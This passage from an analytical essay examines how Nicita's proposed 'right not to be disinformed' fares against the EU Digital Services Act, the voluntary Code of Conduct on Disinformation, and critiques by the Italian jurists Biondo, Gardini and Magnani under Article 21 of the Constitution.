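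These duties leave a lot to judgement, and the Commission is still working out how to enforce them. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, millions of scam advertisements reached users of Facebook and Instagram. The Commission's preliminary finding was that Meta hadn't properly assessed tactics such as fake videos of public figures praising an investment, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged over four annual reports. It suggested verifying advertisers' identities. Meta can reply before any decision. But fraud is an easier case than political disinformation, because hardly anyone defends it and the victims can count their losses. To act against a platform over lies in an election campaign, the Commission would have to show a risk to "civic discourse", which is much harder to measure.

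For disinformation in particular, the EU relies on a code that companies join voluntarily. According to its own page, *The Code*, the Code of Conduct on Disinformation began as a 2018 agreement, which the signatories strengthened in 2022. The Commission endorsed it in February 2025 as a code of conduct under Article 45 of the DSA, effective 1 July. In the code, "disinformation" also covers misinformation.

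Some of its commitments match what Nicita asked for in Lugano. Signatories promise to tell users more about what they see and to make recommender systems more transparent and less likely to spread disinformation. Other commitments go beyond his three examples. Companies agree to keep advertising money, which supported the students in Veles, away from people who spread disinformation. They also agree to use fact-checkers more consistently, so private organisations rather than officials make many of the judgements about what is true.

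The code's weakness is that a company chooses which commitments to accept, can drop some later if it explains why, and can leave by giving notice. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were among the 42 signatories in February 2025, but X wasn't. A large platform that stays in has a reason to take the code seriously, since the Commission may treat full adherence as a suitable way to reduce risk under Article 35, and the annual audit covers the commitments the platform has made. Large platforms outside the code must still reduce the same risks, but they can propose their own measures, and the Commission then has to show that those aren't enough.

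## How Italian reviewers and scholars responded

Italian jurists often debate whether rules like these threaten free speech, but they rarely mention Nicita's book. The book's traceable reception is limited to one magazine notice and two university events.

Scaringella's three-sentence notice in *Formiche*, in a column that also covers four other books, is favourable but doesn't examine the argument. She repeats the book's paradox, that disinformation triumphs even though people have more access to information than before, and says the new rules would always favour the truth. Nicita's own examples don't support so strong a claim, since greater transparency and less profiling don't guarantee that anyone ends up with the truth.

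A month later, on 13 December 2021, Bocconi University's law school in Milan held a discussion of the book. The invitation, Università Bocconi's *Come la disinformazione minaccia la democrazia* (2021), puts a question mark after Nicita's title. It lists an introduction by the constitutional lawyer Oreste Pollicino, seven speakers from five universities and closing remarks by Nicita, but doesn't record what they said. At least two participants had already published views that conflict with a simple reading of the book. Pollicino had criticised the marketplace metaphor in 2017, though for different reasons from Nicita's, and Marco Bassini had argued in 2019 that the right to be informed doesn't include a right to truthful information.

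At the Lugano meeting in November 2022, two doctoral students proposed responses to the same problem. One of them, Marta Taroni, suggested nudging, an idea she took from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. According to the Università della Svizzera italiana, she saw it as a virtuous "counter-manipulation" of the digital marketplace. The term is awkward because Nicita objects to platforms steering people who aren't paying attention, and nudges also rely on inattention. Her example of cookies is easy to defend, since the nudge only reduces the data that a site collects. A nudge towards particular news sources would be much harder to defend, because someone would have to decide which sources deserve to be favoured.

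Andrea Frattolillo wanted public-service media to close the gap between the legal protection of false news and people's right to be informed. He argued that they could do so only if their remit extended beyond broadcasting to all media. The big advantage of this remedy over most others is that it adds reporting without silencing anyone. It would also pay for newsrooms that the market underfunds. But people still have to read the reporting, and in the six-month experiment on American feeds, extra stories from credible outlets had no detectable effect on what participants knew about the news. A public service also needs protection from the government that funds it.

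### Should the marketplace metaphor go?

Nicita wants to abandon the metaphor of the marketplace of ideas because audiences aren't rational. Pollicino, whom Biondo quotes, objects that the digital economy is not a free market, since a few private companies dominate it and competition authorities already accept that they have to intervene, sometimes before any harm occurs. Pollicino argues that if fake news is a failure of the marketplace of ideas, nobody can rule out public intervention there either.

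In his 2023 article, Biondo replies to Pollicino. He does not discuss *Il mercato delle verità*, and the only work by Nicita he cites is the later book with Manganelli, in a footnote. But his defence of the marketplace metaphor also applies to Nicita's demand. He accepts that the marketplace of ideas fails, and says this makes the metaphor useful, because someone who thinks of public debate as a market can ask which known market failure has occurred and what economists would do about it.

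He describes four market failures, following the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Three are familiar problems with news: people underpay for reliable reporting, they can't easily judge its quality, and false stories harm others, as when the public health system has to treat people who refused a vaccine. The fourth is monopoly, which lets a company that controls advertising or an app store decide who reaches the public.

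The same approach helps Biondo see what is wrong with the remedies. If the state subsidises reliable reporting, it has to decide what counts as reliable, which brings back indirect control. If platforms police content, they become private censors, and users will find it hard to challenge them in court, having agreed to their terms of service.

More competition might not help either. The economist Paul Romer proposed a 72% tax on the profits of companies with advertising revenue above a certain limit, partly to break up their power. Biondo responds by quoting a 2020 book by Nicolas Petit, who argued that companies competing to distribute news earn less and may dismiss their fact-checkers to save money. Biondo prefers the European approach, which combines rules against gatekeepers with duties to reduce risks. He would keep the tax in reserve in case companies don't comply or the regulator comes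 to serve their interests.

Biondo's argument rests on a distrust of central authority. He calls the marketplace a "second best" and prefers many people correcting errors after publication to one authority checking beforehand. He quotes the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who suggested that the reason to prefer the market may be the "often evidenced inability" of governments more than the market's proven ability to find the truth.

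I think Biondo and Nicita are not very far apart on what to do about platforms, since both want public rules for them.

 

The table of contents of Nicita's book lists a section on the failures of the marketplace of ideas, but he still calls its replacement a market. In practice, Biondo's view puts the burden of proof on the regulator, who should show that the market has failed and that the remedy will do less harm than the failure. A right not to be disinformed starts from the citizen's claim, so the platform has to justify its selection of content.

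Biondo's version has its own weakness, because he describes the truth that the market reaches as "consensus" but also counts the triumph of a lie as a market failure. If truth were only what people come to accept, a lie that everyone accepted wouldn't be a failure. So he needs a standard from outside the debate, and he says in a footnote that the comparison doesn't rule out objective truths. Such a standard is easy to find for vaccines, because hospitals can count their patients, but much harder to find for a claim that a government has betrayed its voters.

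He also cites evidence that complicates the case for intervention. Herasimenka, Bright and colleagues studied Telegram, a messaging platform with very few rules, and didn't find that posts containing false news did better than posts by professional journalists. The study covers only one platform, but it counts against the assumption that false news does better wherever nobody moderates it.

### Article 21 and the right not to be disinformed

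Article 21 of the Italian Constitution protects everyone's freedom to express their thoughts and forbids censorship of the press. Two recent papers examine whether rules against disinformation are compatible with Article 21. Neither discusses Nicita's book, but both deal with the kind of right he proposes.

Gardini (2025), in *Libertà di espressione, censura, disintermediazione, disinformazione*, argues that citizens have no "right not to be disinformed". Article 21 does not distinguish between true and false content, and the European Court of Human Rights has extended protection to information that people consider false. Spreading a falsehood is therefore not unlawful in itself, though it can become a crime if it endangers public order or safety. Gardini concludes that nobody can demand correct information from other people, because the right to be informed is a right to receive all protected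 speech, including false speech.

This is a serious objection to the name of Nicita's right, but less so to its content. Gardini shows that a reader has no claim against a neighbour who posts nonsense, but not that she has no claim against the platform that pushes it to her. He himself says it's legitimate to ask whether platforms are responsible for what they recommend.

His diagnosis is close to Nicita's. He thinks recommendation systems shut people into groups that hear only their own opinions. He also thinks personalisation is often good for shoppers but "extremely harmful" for citizens, so he would treat the markets for goods and ideas differently, which Coase objected to. He states as a fact that personalised messages based on the data of 80 million Americans substantially affected the result of the 2016 presidential election, but the experiments on feeds don't support effects that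 large.

Gardini's sharpest criticism is of co-regulation. Platforms earn money by holding people's attention, and the DSA requires them to reduce risks that come from the systems they built to do it. He considers it unrealistic to expect them to act against their main interest. He also finds the law too vague, because it doesn't define when a risk becomes systemic or specify whether false content has to be deliberate and harmful before a platform should act on it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that any limit on a freedom be set out in law, but the DSA leaves the details to private companies, which might remove too much, and for commercial reasons. Gardini doesn't fully trust the Commission to supervise them, because it's a political body, and suggests an independent European authority for information.

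His own solution is to bring back professional intermediaries. Anyone in Italy who runs a news site, blog or page with visits or revenue above a certain level would have to belong to the Order of Journalists, which keeps the professional register. He admits that many scholars doubt whether the Order itself is constitutional, and that the government dropped a 2007 plan to register blogs after a furious reaction online.

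Gardini's proposal seems unlikely to restrict speech less than Nicita's, because it would limit who may run a popular site, while a rule about ranking leaves everyone free to publish. It would also have done nothing about the students in Veles, who were outside Italy, and a press card doesn't change what a feed selects. Gardini also sees promise in treating large platforms as publishers with duties of pluralism, under the European Media Freedom Act of 2024. But that would give more editorial responsibility to companies he calls unfit for it.

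Magnani (2026), in *Piattaforme digitali e tradizione costituzionale della libertà di parola*, is more worried about fact-checking. He describes three traditional safeguards for speech: no controls before publication, no limits except those set by statute, and no finding of wrongdoing except by a court. In his view, the European system bypasses them. The definition of disinformation comes from a Commission communication that isn't binding law. Platforms then act on lawful posts through their terms of service, which turns a question about freedom of speech into one about a contract. A user who objects has fewer guarantees than the old media law provided.

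He cites a case from January 2026, when Meta marked a video by the historian Alessandro Barbero as disinformation during the campaign for a referendum on reforming the judiciary. Such a label is supposed to protect the vote, but it could also affect the result.

Magnani notes that the jurist Ugo Ruffolo does not see this as a constitutional problem. Ruffolo argues that the ban on censorship covers the press and not social media posts, and that a platform removing a post is only enforcing an agreement. Most of the Italian courts Magnani cites have taken a similar view. The court in Rome disagreed in December 2019, when it ordered Facebook to restore the page of the far-right movement CasaPound.

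Magnani agrees with Bassini about the right to be informed. He says it covers easy access to information from many sources that no one monopolises, and he doubts that it includes a right to truthful information or that the internet should be an exception. He also warns his colleagues against technological pessimism. He argues that they should be sure of a medium's actual effects, as well as its potential risks, before restricting speech. He notes that they often reason from spectacular cases such as Cambridge Analytica, the Facebook data scandal that Gardini relies on. His advice is good because the measured effects of ranking are small.

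But Magnani welcomes rules on transparency, misleading advertising and the use of algorithms for political profiling, and he bases them on the right to be informed. His criticism therefore does not apply to two of Nicita's three examples from Lugano, transparency and control of profiling, even though he is wary of the whole European approach. He objects when somebody has to rule on whether a lawful statement is true.

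### Nicita on a "Ministry of Truth"

Nicita has also objected to certifying news, at least when the state does it. In January 2024 Federico Mollicone of the governing party Fratelli d'Italia, who chaired the Chamber of Deputies' culture committee, told *la Repubblica* that Italy should work on digital certification of news. Nicita, by then deputy leader of the Democratic Party's senators, replied that disinformation was a serious and urgent problem but that putting stamps on news wouldn't solve it. He warned against the "Orwellian temptation of the Ministry of Truth", which he said resurfaced on the right from time to time. He argued that an official stamp could harm both freedom of expression and the right to be informed.

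The quotations come from Razzante (2024), *Il centrodestra, le fake news e la tentazione di controllare la verità*, a column of 9 January that sides with Mollicone. Razzante says that no such bill existed and that the left exploited Mollicone's words. So Nicita was attacking a political opponent over a remark in an interview, which tests his principles less than a proposal from his own party would.

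The one exception he would accept was a label showing that artificial intelligence had produced an entire item, as his party had proposed in a bill. This fits his general approach, because such a label shows how an item was made without anyone having to judge whether it's true.

Nicita's reply addresses Gardini's and Magnani's fear of a state that decides what is true, but not their fear of private companies doing so under pressure from public authorities. Meta didn't need a ministry to label Barbero's video. Nicita's slides lean towards co-regulation, which under the European code can include fact-checkers chosen by the platforms. If official stamps can harm the right to be informed, he would have to explain why a stamp from a company with hundreds of millions of users is any safer.
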